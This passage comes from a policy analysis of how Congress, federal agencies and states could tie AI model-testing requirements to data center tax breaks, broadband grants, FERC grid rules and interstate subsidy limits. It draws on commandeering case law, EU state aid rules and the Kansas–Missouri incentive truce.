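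The connection to broadband is also weak. The order required NTIA to explain how a patchwork of state AI laws threatens BEAD networks. A commentator in Broadband Breakfast's *Uncertain Reactions to the Executive Order on AI and BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* read this requirement as an attempt to satisfy the courts' demand for a related purpose. Bullock finds the explanation hard to take seriously, because a law requiring AI companies to publish safety plans does not obstruct anyone laying cable.

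States would have a harder time arguing that the condition is coercive. Divided among the program's 56 states and territories, $21 billion averages a one-time payment of $375 million each, a small part of a typical state's budget. The timing might help them, because they received their allocations in 2023, before anybody mentioned AI laws, and the Court in *NFIB* objected to conditions that states could not have foreseen.

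A recent ruling favours the states. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island held that the Transportation Department had exceeded its authority, acted arbitrarily and violated the Constitution's limits on spending conditions by requiring grant recipients to cooperate in enforcing federal immigration law. But Bullock notes that Congress exempted NTIA's BEAD decisions from the usual law against arbitrary agency action. Courts reviewing claims under the BEAD statute may overturn those decisions only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. He thinks states would still have a decent chance, since a claim that NTIA exceeded its powers might fall outside that restriction.

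The main effect so far has been delay. NTIA had promised guidance on the money, and on which states were ineligible, by March 11, 2026, but postponed it to review comments (Broadband Breakfast, *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding*, 2026). At the end of June the agency's head, Arielle Roth, told a House subcommittee that guidance on about $20 billion would come "this summer" (Roll Call, *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*, 2026). On September 3 the administration let states use part of the money for another round of construction (Neenan, *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round*, 2026). As of September 30, states were still waiting for rules on the rest (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026). No state seems to have sued over the AI condition, perhaps because NTIA had not yet refused anyone money on that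 ground.

It is hard to tell whether the threat changed any state's law. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, while the money was on hold. Colorado had repealed the AI discrimination law that the order criticised by name, and a federal proposal that month still singled it out, according to Sequeira (2026) in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. But Colorado's governor had long disliked the law, so its repeal is weak evidence that the threat worked. Bullock expects the pressure to work best on Republican-led states, because their politicians would rather avoid a fight with the administration. He also quotes two commentators who think smaller rural states need the money more than California or New York does.

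On November 3, 2026, California accepted $1.4 billion in BEAD construction money while disputing the federal conditions attached to it. Consumer advocates had objected, fearing that the terms would nullify the state's net neutrality law, which requires internet providers to treat all traffic alike. The state said it still meant to enforce that law, along with its rules on which phone companies must serve every customer in an area (Neenan 2026, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*). It also wrote to the Commerce Department that the grant terms were vague and did not override state law. The administration gave the letter little weight, according to Neenan's *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (2026). The vagueness objection is useful to have on record because *Dole* requires funding conditions to be clear. The disputed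 terms concern telecommunications, but a state could respond to an AI condition in the same way.

If a court rules that NTIA may withhold broadband money from states that regulate AI, a later administration could try withholding it from states that subsidise untested developers. If the court rules against NTIA, safety advocates who want that condition will need Congress to write it into a grant program more closely related to AI.

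### Federal taxes

Congress can also tax conduct it wants to discourage. In *NFIB*, the Court held that Congress could not use its commerce power to make people buy health insurance, but could charge those who went without it, because the charge worked as a tax. It was lower than the price of insurance, the tax authorities collected it, and people who paid it instead of buying insurance broke no law. The Court contrasted this charge with the child labor tax it had struck down in *Bailey v. Drexel Furniture* (1922). That tax looked like a punishment because it took a tenth of a company's yearly profit for employing even one child, applied only to companies that knew the child's age, and gave enforcement powers to the Labor Department.

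Withholding a tax benefit is safer still, since nobody has a right to a deduction. Representative Rob Bresnahan, a Pennsylvania Republican, proposed a version of this in June 2026. Ripon Advance's *Bresnahan's Local Control Protection Act addresses data center development* (2026) reports that his bill would make federal tax incentives depend on a community benefit agreement, a contract in which the developer promises benefits to local people. The bill would also protect municipalities from developers' lawsuits when they refuse data centers, which could have helped Saline Township. It uses federal tax law to strengthen local bargaining over local matters, but Congress could also make tax incentives depend on model testing.

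The obvious benefit to use is the rule that lets companies deduct the full cost of servers in the first year. For a company that buys $30 billion of equipment, the lower estimate for Saline, the deduction saves $6.3 billion at the 21 percent corporate tax rate. Without the first-year rule, the company would get the same deduction in stages over about six tax years. At a discount rate of 8 percent a year, that delay would cost it roughly $800 million, more than three times the value of Saline Township's abatement over 12 years. This assumes the company has enough profit to use the deduction at once. The condition would also have to apply to the models that run on the equipment, because the equipment's owner is often not the developer.

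### Rules for companies

Congress's simplest option is to regulate developers directly. The commerce power plainly covers companies that sell AI models across the country, so Congress could require every frontier developer to let CAISI test its models before release. *NFIB*'s bar on compelling people to enter commerce does not apply, because a frontier developer is already doing business. Developers might object on First Amendment grounds to rules that require them to publish information, and the December order raises the same objection to state disclosure laws. A testing requirement would be easier to defend if the results went only to the government.

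A president could do much less without Congress. The export controls on Anthropic's models rested on an existing statute. The Biden administration tried to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government gather information from industry, to make frontier developers report to the Commerce Department. Bullock calls that attempt controversial. Neither law clearly authorises compulsory safety tests for every frontier model.

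Congress could also regulate siting directly. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, introduced a resolution in August 2026 that calls for a 2,500-foot buffer between data centers and homes, according to TechRadar's *A step too far?* A House resolution expresses an opinion and is not legally binding. To make the buffer law, Congress would have to bar companies from building inside it, because under *Murphy* it could not bar counties from approving such projects.

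### One safety rule, drafted seven ways

If Congress barred tax abatements for frontier developers that CAISI has not tested, the law's chances in court would depend heavily on whom its text addressed.

| Draft | Tool | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| No state or local government may grant an abatement to an untested frontier developer | Order to governments | Fails under *Murphy* |
| County assessors must check for a CAISI certificate before granting an abatement | Order to local officials | Fails under *Printz* |
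| Federal law preempts any abatement for an untested frontier developer | Preemption | Probably fails |
| A state that accepts a certain federal grant must prevent such abatements | Funding condition | Survives if Congress enacts it clearly and the grant is related and not too large |
| A company that takes an abatement for a site running untested frontier models owes a federal tax equal to the abatement | Tax | Probably survives |
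| No company may accept an abatement for a site running untested frontier models | Rule for companies | Probably survives |
| No company may release a frontier model before CAISI has tested it | Rule for companies | Survives, subject to First Amendment objections |

The preemption draft is the most likely to mislead, because Congress does restrict state taxation. For example, it has banned taxes on internet access. That ban protects internet providers and their customers from a tax, so a court can read it as giving private parties a right. A ban on abatements gives private parties no right and only takes a choice away from the state, as the gambling law did.

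Congress would gain little by following the approach upheld in *Reno v. Condon* and banning everyone, public or private, from granting tax abatements, since only governments can grant them. The approach might work for other concessions. Private companies also sell land, so Congress could perhaps forbid anyone, including a county, to sell it cheaply to an untested developer.

The draft that forbids companies to accept abatements has a precedent in the gambling law, which not only gave an order to the states but also banned private operators from running sports betting that state law authorised. The Court struck down both parts, the private ban because it thought Congress would not have wanted it without the order to the states. A careful drafter would therefore write the rule for companies without an order to the states. An opponent could still argue that a rule about accepting abatements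 is aimed at the governments that grant them. The tax draft is open to the same objection and might also look like a penalty, although a tax equal to the abatement would leave the company no worse off than if it had never received one.

Even a valid rule could fail because of its wording. The original wording denies abatements to a "frontier developer", but the applicant at Saline was Oracle, so the township could still have granted the abatement and OpenAI could have run untested models at the site. The tax draft and the draft forbidding companies to accept abatements therefore refer to the site and the models on it. The phrase "tested by CAISI" is also loose, because a developer would qualify even if its model did badly. The statute would need a deadline for testing, since a company could otherwise be denied an abatement because CAISI was too busy to test its model.

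The abatement is also a small incentive. At Saline it is worth less than 1 percent of the cost of the equipment, so Oracle could give it up and let its customer skip the tests. A company could not avoid a direct rule on releasing models by giving up a tax break, and the rule would also cover data centers that never received an abatement. If Congress were willing to pass any of these drafts, it could pass the direct rule, and local tax breaks would no longer matter to model testing.

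### What a state can do to its counties

The rule against commandeering protects counties from the federal government only because they are parts of a state, so it doesn't protect them from the state itself. In *Hunter v. Pittsburgh* (1907), the Supreme Court let Pennsylvania merge the city of Allegheny into Pittsburgh although most of Allegheny's voters had opposed it. The Court reasoned that a state creates its local governments and may enlarge, shrink or abolish them. The federal Constitution therefore usually allows a state legislature to take back zoning powers it has delegated.

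West Virginia law forbids counties and municipalities to limit the creation of data centers "in any way", according to The Regulatory Review. Congress could not give that order to counties directly and would have to give data center companies a right to build instead. Like Box Elder County, the state legislature used national security to justify building data centers, citing competition with China and the threat of cyberattacks. The reported terms do not suggest that it asked the companies for anything on security in return. Other states have required local officials to decide on permits faster or have narrowed the grounds on which they may refuse. If a state's list of permitted grounds left out AI safety, local officials there could not refuse a permit for that reason. Whether they can do so elsewhere is still an open question.

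Many state constitutions give cities "home rule", a degree of independence from the legislature. Ohio's, for example, lets cities adopt local regulations that do not conflict with the state's general laws. Trenton's voters used their city charter to ban large data centers, but the legislature might be able to undo the ban by passing a general law on the subject.

Few state legislatures may want to override local decisions on data centers. Reason's Britschgi notes that states have overridden local zoning, with some success, to get more housing built, because legislators tend to favour growth more than neighbours do. He doubts this will happen for data centers, since governors who once welcomed them are now issuing orders against them. New York's governor used state power in the opposite direction from West Virginia, pausing large data centers whether or not a town wanted them.

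A state could also adopt the invented rule in the form that Congress cannot use. The Michigan legislature could forbid its townships to grant abatements for sites that run untested models, or add testing to the clean energy and wage conditions on its sales tax exemption. It could not make CAISI run the tests, but it could accept proof that a qualified body had run them. The administration might call such a law "onerous" and withhold grants. If Congress had passed the FRONTIER Act by then, a developer might argue that the act preempted the law as an AI rule. The more immediate problem, which counties also face, is that a company that disliked Michigan's condition could look for a site in another state.

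## How far does federal power reach into utility decisions?

Michigan's utility commission approved the contract to supply power to Saline Township's data center, but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), an independent agency, regulates the interstate grid. In October 2025 the Trump administration asked FERC to set national rules for connecting data centers to the grid. FERC has since done part of what the administration wanted, but none of its decisions has been about AI models.

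### The line between federal and state regulation

In 1935, Congress divided the regulation of electricity between the federal government and the states, in what is now the Federal Power Act. FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales, which are sales of power to a company that will resell it. It must ensure that the rates, and the practices that directly affect them, are just and reasonable and not unduly discriminatory. States regulate retail sales to the final customer, local distribution lines and the siting of power plants. FERC has no authority over rates for wholesale sales within the separate grid that serves most of Texas.

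A data center is a retail customer, so states have traditionally regulated its connection. But a data center that draws hundreds of megawatts often connects directly to high-voltage transmission lines. Grid owners may have to build new lines and substations to serve it, and the cost goes into transmission rates that FERC regulates. FERC already regulates how power plants connect to the same lines.

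The data center's utility usually buys transmission on its behalf and then sells it power at retail. At Saline, FERC regulates the terms on which DTE gets transmission service, and Michigan regulates DTE's contract with Oracle's subsidiary. Some states let large customers buy transmission separately from the power, and in *New York v. FERC* (2002) the Supreme Court confirmed that FERC regulates those purchases too.

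### The Energy Department's request

On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright sent FERC a proposal for national rules on connecting loads above 20 megawatts to the interstate grid. By law FERC had to consider the proposal but did not have to adopt it. According to White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules* (2026), Wright wanted standard deposits, joint studies of new data centers and new power plants, and a rule that data centers pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need.

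The department gave four reasons why FERC had the power to do this, summarised in Wilson and Li (2026), *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*. First, connecting a large load is part of providing open access to the grid, just as connecting a power plant is. Second, it directly affects wholesale rates. Third, the customer is asking for transmission service, which FERC regulates. Fourth, the rules would leave retail sales and siting to the states.

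The argument about wholesale rates could justify federal control over almost any electricity decision, because nearly all of them affect those rates. The Supreme Court addressed this in *FERC v. Electric Power Supply Association* (2016) by limiting FERC to practices that directly affect wholesale rates. State regulators opposed the proposal, and FERC collected more than 3,500 pages of comments.

### The December 2025 order on PJM

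Before answering Wright, FERC decided a narrower case about PJM Interconnection, the country's largest grid operator, which covers all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM expects its peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, 30 of them from data centers. Some companies wanted to build data centers beside power plants and take much of their electricity directly from those plants.

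FERC found that PJM's tariff, its published rules and prices, did not make clear what such customers should pay for. Its *Order On Show Cause Proceeding Directing Compliance Filings Establishing Paper Hearing* (2025) required their utilities to choose among three kinds of transmission service: the ordinary kind, a new one that guarantees grid power up to a fixed limit, and a new one without the guarantee. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* reports that FERC affirmed the states' "exclusive authority" over retail terms and the siting of power plants, and put off the questions in Wright's proposal.

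In March 2026 FERC denied a complaint that asked it to establish PJM's authority to refuse large loads, according to RTO Insider. FERC said it was dealing with the issues in other cases. PJM therefore still had no clear authority to turn away a data center, even if there was not enough electricity to supply it.

### Six orders in place of a national rule

On June 18, 2026, FERC issued orders to the six regional grid operators it regulates, which serve nearly two-thirds of the country's electricity demand. It preliminarily found that their tariffs were unjust and unreasonable because they lacked clear rules for large loads. Each operator had 60 days to defend its tariff or propose changes. FERC raised the large-load threshold from Wright's 20 megawatts to 50 and asked for studies of new loads within 60 to 90 days. It also asked for agreements that commit a large load's utility to a minimum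 payment toward grid upgrades, so that other customers would not pay for lines built for a data center that never opened.

FERC claimed exclusive authority over how grid operators study requests for transmission service. States kept control of retail terms, which companies may sell power at retail, and the siting and construction of data centers. FERC wrote in the PJM version of the order, *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), that it "need not comprehensively address" its power over other aspects of connecting large loads.

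FERC had legal and political reasons to limit its orders to operators it already regulates. Wilson and Li think these orders will survive state lawsuits better than a national rule would have. Gulstone, Forshay and colleagues (2026) report in *FERC Advances New Oversight Framework for Large Loads and Co-Located Generation* that FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, also presented the separate orders as legally durable. Commissioner Judy Chang hoped that dropping the department's broad claim would ease state regulators' concerns, and invited them to object if it didn't. White & Case points out that the approach has its own legal risk, because FERC relied mostly on comments about a general rule when it found fault with six particular tariffs.

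Commissioner David LaCerte said that FERC had held back from using its full authority over transmission and would "not hesitate to do so if our hand is forced". But the wider power he meant was still over transmission. The June orders concern cost, speed and reliability, and a national agency with that mandate has no more reason than Michigan's commission to ask what the computers will run.

### The rejected plan for power shortages

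On August 13, PJM asked FERC to approve a plan for power shortages in its region. According to PJM's summary, new large loads that had not brought enough of their own generation would have to cut their use before other customers. FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9. Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, reports that FERC found the plan intruded on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory. The problem was apparently that PJM would have ranked retail customers, and states regulate retail service.

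The Michigan Public Service Commission had already imposed much the same term at Saline, where DTE must cut the data center's power before any other customer's. A state commission can therefore require this of one utility, although PJM could not get federal approval to apply it across its 13-state grid. According to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026), the result leaves the issue largely to the states.

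FERC did accept PJM's definition of a large load and its proposal for a registry of them, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice*.

Grid operators answered the June orders on November 16, about as late as FERC's longest extension allowed. PJM proposed a single one-year review of new loads and new power plants together, much longer than the 60 to 90 days FERC wanted for studying loads alone. Other operators focused on flexible demand, customers that bring their own generation, and clearer cost information, according to Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. Other parties have 30 days to respond, so FERC will probably not rule until 2027.

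### Requiring states to consider a policy

Congress can also influence state utility commissions by requiring them to consider policies, as it did in the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 (PURPA). The act, which aimed to save energy after the 1973 oil shock, listed eleven standards, such as charging different prices at different times of day. State commissions had to consider each standard for the utilities they regulated, give public notice, hold a hearing and decide in writing. They could reject every standard if they gave their reasons.

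Mississippi and its utility commission sued, and a federal district court struck down the main parts of the act. In *FERC v. Mississippi* (1982), the Supreme Court reversed that decision and upheld the duty to consider by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that because Congress could have taken over the regulation of private utilities completely, it could take the milder step of letting states continue to regulate them on condition that they considered federal proposals. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented, arguing that the act conscripted state agencies into the national bureaucracy. She later wrote *New York v. United States*, one of the main decisions against commandeering. The Court has nevertheless continued to treat PURPA as valid because it required only consideration, in a field that Congress could have taken over.

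Congress has since added other standards to the list, including one on electric vehicle charging in 2021. In September 2026, the House passed a bill on data centers' power costs that uses the same method.

### Whether Congress could add AI safety to the list

Congress could probably require commissions to consider a standard on AI safety. The standard might say that a large power contract should require the customer to show that any frontier developer using its computers complies with AI safety law. This requirement fits the reasoning of *FERC v. Mississippi* because Congress could regulate these contracts itself and commissions would remain free to reject the standard. A state could reply that the 1978 standards dealt with electricity, which commissions already regulated, while this one would make them work on a different subject. No court has decided that question.

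The larger doubt is whether the standard would achieve anything. PURPA allows a commission to adopt a standard only as far as state law permits, and Michigan's commission would probably say that software, like water use, is outside its authority. A commission that adopted the standard would need another body to judge whether a developer had complied.

Enforcement would also be awkward. If the utility cut off a data center because OpenAI had broken a safety law, a termination payment like the one at Saline would protect the utility's other customers. But Oracle would owe that payment for OpenAI's violation, unless the contract between the two companies passed the cost to OpenAI.

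The hearings on a federal standard might be more useful than the standard itself. PURPA gave the energy secretary a right to take part when state commissions considered its standards. If Congress gave CAISI the same right, commissioners would hear from people who test AI models. But this would probably happen only once per utility, because PURPA requires a commission to consider a standard for the utility as a whole, not for each new contract.

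### Whether FERC could attach safety terms itself

FERC could do much less without new legislation. The closest precedent is *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976), which concerned FERC's predecessor. Civil rights groups asked the commission to make regulated companies end job discrimination. The Supreme Court agreed that this was an important national goal, but held that the commission's duty to serve the public interest did not let it pursue every such goal. It could act on discrimination only where it affected rates, for example by refusing to let a company charge customers for the costs of its illegal conduct.

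By the same reasoning, FERC could consider AI safety only where it affected the price or supply of electricity, for example if a federal order suspending a model left other customers to pay for a data center's unused transmission lines. The payment agreements that FERC has already asked for would reduce this risk, and they work the same way whether the data center closes because of a safety order or its owner's bankruptcy.

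Refusing to connect an unsafe developer's data center would also invite a claim of undue discrimination, because two data centers that draw the same power at the same place have the same effect on the grid, whatever models they run. The refusal would directly affect the utility that had asked for transmission, and only indirectly the developer.

FERC has a stronger claim over data centers when it acts to protect reliability. Section 215 of the Federal Power Act covers all users, owners and operators of the bulk power system, including those in Texas. FERC's *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026), issued in July, gave that nonprofit, known as NERC, until December 31 to propose standards for data centers and other "computational loads". NERC writes mandatory standards for the grid under FERC's supervision, and it had documented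 several disturbances that such loads caused or made worse. The law firm Nelson Mullins (2026) thinks this may be the first time FERC has considered putting reliability duties directly on a class of electricity consumers.

Reliability standards can include cybersecurity, so FERC could plausibly require data centers to secure the equipment that controls their power use against hackers. It might also argue that a frontier model able to attack the grid threatens reliability, and that data centers should run only tested models. That argument is much weaker, because Section 215 covers the operation of the grid and the equipment connected to it, and an attacker could use a model running in another country.

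The new registries could be more useful to safety officials than any standard FERC could write. In October NERC asked FERC to approve two new categories of registered company, one for owners of computational loads and one for their operators. PJM's registry will cover large loads in its region. Together, the two registries could supply much of the site list that the FRONTIER Act's registry would lack, but neither seems designed to record which developer's models run at each site.

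PJM's *CIFP Framework for Service During Periods of Insufficient Resource Adequacy* (2026) proposed sharing its registry with states, utilities and federal regulators, subject to data safeguards. CAISI might also not qualify for access, because it is not a regulator.

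## What happened when governments tried to limit local subsidies?

A state that ties its tax breaks to model testing may lose data centers to its neighbours, and a limit on what every state can offer would reduce that risk. Enforcing the limit would probably require reviewing deals before they took effect, and a national safety body could take part in the review. The European Union has controlled its members' subsidies in this way since 1958. Americans have tried to limit subsidies with a federal tax, a lawsuit, rules on federal money, a truce and an interstate compact, mostly without success.

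### The European Union's state aid rules

Article 107 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids state aid unless an exception applies. It defines state aid as a measure that uses state resources, favours certain companies or products, distorts or threatens to distort competition, and affects trade between member countries. The ban applies to local as well as national governments, and it covers cheap land and discounted power as well as cash and tax breaks. An abatement like the one at Saline Township would almost certainly have been state aid, since the township gave up revenue for a single site in an industry that can choose between countries. A tax cut for every company in a country usually is not state aid, because it doesn't favour particular companies.

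Under Article 108, a government must tell the European Commission about planned aid and may not pay it until the Commission has decided. The Commission normally has two months for a first review. If it has doubts, it opens a full investigation, in which competitors and other governments can comment. It can then approve the aid, with or without conditions, or forbid it. A competitor that learns of an early payment can go to a court in its own country, which must enforce the ban. If the Commission finds that a government has paid aid it should not have, the government must recover the money from the company with interest, going back as far as ten years.

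Most aid skips this review. Governments can give a company up to €300,000 over three years without telling the Commission, and standing exemptions cover common purposes such as training, research and investment in poorer regions. To prevent poaching, the exemption for regional investment requires a company to confirm that it has not moved the same activity from elsewhere in Europe in the previous two years, and to promise not to do so for two years afterwards. The Commission revises these exemptions from time to time, and in December 2025 it raised the limits below which governments can pay companies for public services without advance notice, according to CMS's *European Commission adopts new SGEI decision declaring compatibility of public service compensation*.

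Two Irish tax rulings let Apple's subsidiaries attribute most of their profit to head offices that existed largely on paper, so Ireland taxed very little of it. The Commission decided in 2016 that the rulings were illegal aid. A lower EU court annulled that decision in 2020, but the Court of Justice restored it on September 10, 2024. Ireland therefore had to recover €13 billion in tax, and Law Society of Ireland's *CJEU backs commission in Apple tax case* (2024) reports that it would begin moving the money out of an escrow account. Cleary Gottlieb's *Commission v. Ireland and Others (C-465/20 P)* (2024) puts the total with interest at €14.3 billion. American counties don't have to take back tax breaks they still want to give, but Ireland had to recover this money after arguing in court for eight years that Apple should keep it.

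The Commission can also act when a government departs from an approved plan. It had approved tax breaks for companies in Madeira, a Portuguese island region, to help the local economy. In 2020 it found that Portugal had not run the scheme as approved, and the Court of Justice has since upheld that finding, according to the European Commission. A safety condition on a data center would need similar follow-up, because the site may operate for decades after the county's vote.

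Europe's governments accepted these rules because they were giving up tariffs at the same time, and each had reason to fear that its neighbours would replace tariffs with subsidies. They put the rules in a treaty and gave enforcement to the Commission, which does not need the offending government's consent. The Commission gives orders directly to national governments, which must then correct their own regions and towns. Congress cannot give American states such orders because of the rule against commandeering, which the Supreme Court applied to sports gambling in *Murphy*.

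The system does not keep rich governments from outspending poor ones. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Commission loosened the rules to help companies with energy costs. It approved about €672 billion of aid under the looser rules that year, 53 percent of it from Germany and 24 percent from France. Governments do not have to spend all the aid approved, but poorer countries could hardly have asked for as much.

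### Aid for data centers in Europe

Selective aid for a data center has to comply with these rules, which have kept some governments from giving as much as they wanted. Germany's governing parties promised in their coalition agreement to include data centers in a scheme that lowers electricity prices for industry. Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, asked for a legal opinion on whether the rules allowed this. Koenig and Graf (2026), in *On the Eligibility of Data Centres under the Clean Industrial Deal*, concluded that the relief would be state aid and that data centers are not on the list of eligible industries.

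The list has 91 industries and favors those that use a lot of electricity and trade heavily across the EU's borders, since they might move abroad if power is expensive. An industry has to score at least 5 percent on both measures. Data centers easily use enough power, but they would fall short on trade, which the Commission measures by imports and exports. Koenig and Graf propose counting data flows as well. They also argue that the Commission could approve the aid directly under the treaty, because factories depend on data centers and data centers can move abroad more easily than factories that need raw materials nearby. Their client wants the subsidy, so their account of the obstacles is more persuasive than their proposed ways around them.

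The Commission approved a budget of €3.8 billion for the German scheme through 2028, according to Bloomberg Tax's *European Union Gazettes EC Decision Approving German Regime* (2026). The government pays half the average wholesale price on half of a company's eligible electricity use, but may not push the price below €50 per megawatt-hour. If the wholesale price were €90, the floor would limit the discount to €40. A data center drawing a steady 100 megawatts would get that discount on 438,000 megawatt-hours a year if it were eligible, saving about €17.5 million. A German state or town could not make up for the exclusion with a similar payment of its own, since that would be state aid too.

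In October 2025 the European Commission published notices that it did not object to two other aid programs. One funds grants in Hungary for data processing, hosting and related work, with a budget of 26 billion forints (European Commission's *Authorisation for State aid pursuant to Articles 107 and 108* (2025)). The other is a Spanish program that also covers this industry (European Commission).

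Sweden's experience suggests that a subsidy can comply with Europe's rules without being a good one. Sweden let data centers pay less than 2 percent of the normal electricity tax, according to Lind's *Attracting Multinational Tech-Companies Through Environmental Tax Incentives*, which estimates that this saved them more than 500 million kronor (about €50 million) a year. Many domestic companies got nothing, because the rules excluded centers that rent out space to other companies' servers. A 2022 audit by the Swedish NAO, *Poorly prepared initiative on reduced energy tax for data centres*, also found that a few major companies received most of the benefit and that the government had never analysed the results. Sweden ended the tax cut in 2023.

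The Swedish auditors also found that tax officials had trouble working out who had access to a data center's equipment and what business they were doing there. Anyone enforcing a safety condition at a site like Saline, where OpenAI is the customer of a tenant, would need the same information.

### A federal tax on subsidies

In the mid-1990s two officials of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, Melvin Burstein and Arthur Rolnick, urged Congress to end what they called the economic war among the states. David Minge, a Democratic representative from Minnesota, turned a version of their idea into a bill, which he reintroduced in 1999. ProPublica's *Distorting Subsidies Limitation Act of 1999* describes a federal excise tax on any business that benefits from a targeted state or local subsidy, meaning one designed to make a business move to a place or stay there.

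Minge's tax fell on the company, so it would probably survive the later ruling in *Murphy*, for the same reason as the federal tax on abatements for untested models. It did not need any state's agreement. But it would have upset the governors, mayors and companies that made the deals, and few voters would have noticed any benefit. The 1999 bill had four cosponsors, and Congress took no action on it after the day he introduced it. Minge lost his seat the following year.

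The definition would also have caused trouble. A state could have argued, as the National Taxpayers Union does now, that its sales tax exemption for data centers was a general policy rather than a targeted subsidy. Minge would presumably have answered that states pass these exemptions specifically to attract data centers. Legislators say so often enough that a court might have agreed with him.

### The Cuno lawsuit

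Ohio and the city of Toledo offered the carmaker DaimlerChrysler tax breaks to expand its operations there: an exemption from local property tax and a credit against a state business tax for investing in new equipment. A group that included Toledo taxpayers sued, arguing that the tax breaks violated the Constitution's Commerce Clause by favouring investment inside Ohio (U.S. Supreme Court's *DaimlerChrysler Corp. et al. v. Cuno et al* (2006)).

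In 2004 a federal appeals court struck down Ohio's investment tax credit but left the property tax exemption alone. It reasoned that the credit reduced a company's tax on its existing Ohio business only if the company expanded in Ohio rather than in another state. The exemption only prevented new tax on a new factory. The ruling worried governors because most states had similar credits. The Congressional Research Service's *State Investment Tax Credits, the Commerce Clause, and DaimlerChrysler v. Cuno* describes bills in both houses of Congress that would have authorised such credits.

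The Supreme Court dismissed the challenge to the credit in May 2006 without deciding whether it was constitutional. The taxpayers had no standing, the right to sue over a harm to oneself, because the credit might bring in enough business that Ohio lost no money, and nobody could know whether legislators would cut the plaintiffs' taxes if the credit ended. Another state might have standing, but it would be challenging a kind of tax break that it probably offers itself. State courts have their own rules on standing, though taxpayers who challenged North Carolina's incentives for the computer maker Dell lost in state court in 2007.

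Even if the challengers had won *Cuno*, the ruling might not have affected data centers much. Their main state benefit is the exemption from sales and use tax. This is more like the property tax exemption that the appeals court accepted, because a company owes Georgia no sales tax on servers until it buys them for use there. The ruling would have been more useful against the income tax credits that some states also give data centers, according to CBPP.

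### Limits on federal money

Congress has had some success in controlling its own contribution to local subsidies. Investors accept a lower interest rate on state and local bonds because they pay no federal income tax on the interest. Governments once passed this advantage on to businesses by issuing bonds to finance company factories. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 generally makes the interest taxable if private businesses use more than 10 percent of the money and account for more than 10 percent of the repayment. It exempts bonds for listed purposes, which include airports and rental housing but not data centers, and caps the total that each state can issue for many of these purposes.

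A county therefore can't ordinarily give a data center tax-exempt financing. The limit works because the Internal Revenue Service can take the exemption away, which would alarm potential bond buyers. But in Missouri and Georgia, a local authority can issue taxable bonds, take legal title to a company's building and lease it back, which lowers the company's property tax. Cities also kept the tax exemption for sports stadium bonds. A bond loses the exemption only if private businesses account for more than 10 percent of both its use and its repayment, so a city could charge the team very little and repay the bonds from its own taxes. This gave cities a reason to offer larger subsidies, although the rule was meant to discourage them.

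Other federal rules target relocation. Since 1998, cities have not been able to use Community Development Block Grants, a large federal program for local development, to help a company move if its old area would lose a significant number of jobs. The housing department treats the loss of 500 jobs as significant in any area and the loss of 25 or fewer as insignificant. Job-training grants carry a similar ban. These rules probably keep federal money out of the most obvious cases of poaching, but a city can spend its grant on sidewalks and use its own money for the company. The rules affect a new data center only if it replaces one somewhere else. Congress has also encouraged local subsidies. The CHIPS Act of 2022 required chipmakers to obtain a state or local incentive before they could get a federal grant.

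### The truce between Kansas and Missouri

The Kansas City area lies on both sides of the border between Kansas and Missouri, so a company can change states while keeping the same workers. *Interjurisdictional Competition and Coordination* (Kim 2023) uses a local foundation's records to measure what the states spent on such moves from 2009 to 2019. Kansas spent $199 million to attract 76 companies with 7,449 jobs from Missouri, and Missouri spent $212 million to attract 35 companies with 6,565 jobs from Kansas. Kansas gained a net 884 jobs. The two states' combined spending of $411 million comes to about $465,000 for each of those jobs, not counting local property tax abatements.

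This spending looks strange in Kim's model. Suppose that a company is worth 20 to the people of the state that hosts it, and that 80 percent of this benefit also reaches the neighbouring state, whose residents can commute to the new jobs. Suppose too that when one state raises its bid, nine-tenths of the increase in its chance of winning comes from a fall in the neighbour's chance. The bid is then worth only 20 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9), or 5.6, to the bidder's residents, so each state should bid low and let the other pay. Kim concludes that politicians probably also valued the credit for winning. If that credit were worth 5 to a governor, the most the state would want to bid would rise to 10.6.

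Governor Sam Brownback of Kansas particularly needed credit for attracting companies because he had pointed to arrivals from Missouri as proof that his large tax cuts worked. In 2014 Missouri offered to stop paying companies to move if Kansas did the same. Kansas objected that it might need incentives to keep companies from leaving the area altogether, and that Missouri's local governments offered longer tax abatements. Two years later, when his tax cuts were widely seen as a failure, Brownback made his own offer, with an exception for companies that invested at least $10 million in a new building, but Missouri refused.

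Missouri and Kansas agreed to a truce in 2019, when both had new governors. Missouri passed a law that barred incentives under four state programs for companies moving from certain Kansas counties, provided that Kansas took similar action (Missouri House of Representatives, *Interstate Business Incentives*). The law was set to expire in August 2025. Kansas issued an executive order telling its commerce department not to pay companies for what the Kansas Governor's Office called "simply moving employees from one side of the state line to the other". Kansas City, Missouri, limited its own tax breaks more than five months later, after it had offered generous terms to Waddell & Reed, a financial company on the Kansas side (KCUR, *Kansas City, Missouri, Won't Tempt Kansas Companies Across The State Line*). Kim puts the local offer at $35 million and the state's at $62 million. Missouri said the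 deal predated the truce, and the company stayed in Kansas after a merger.

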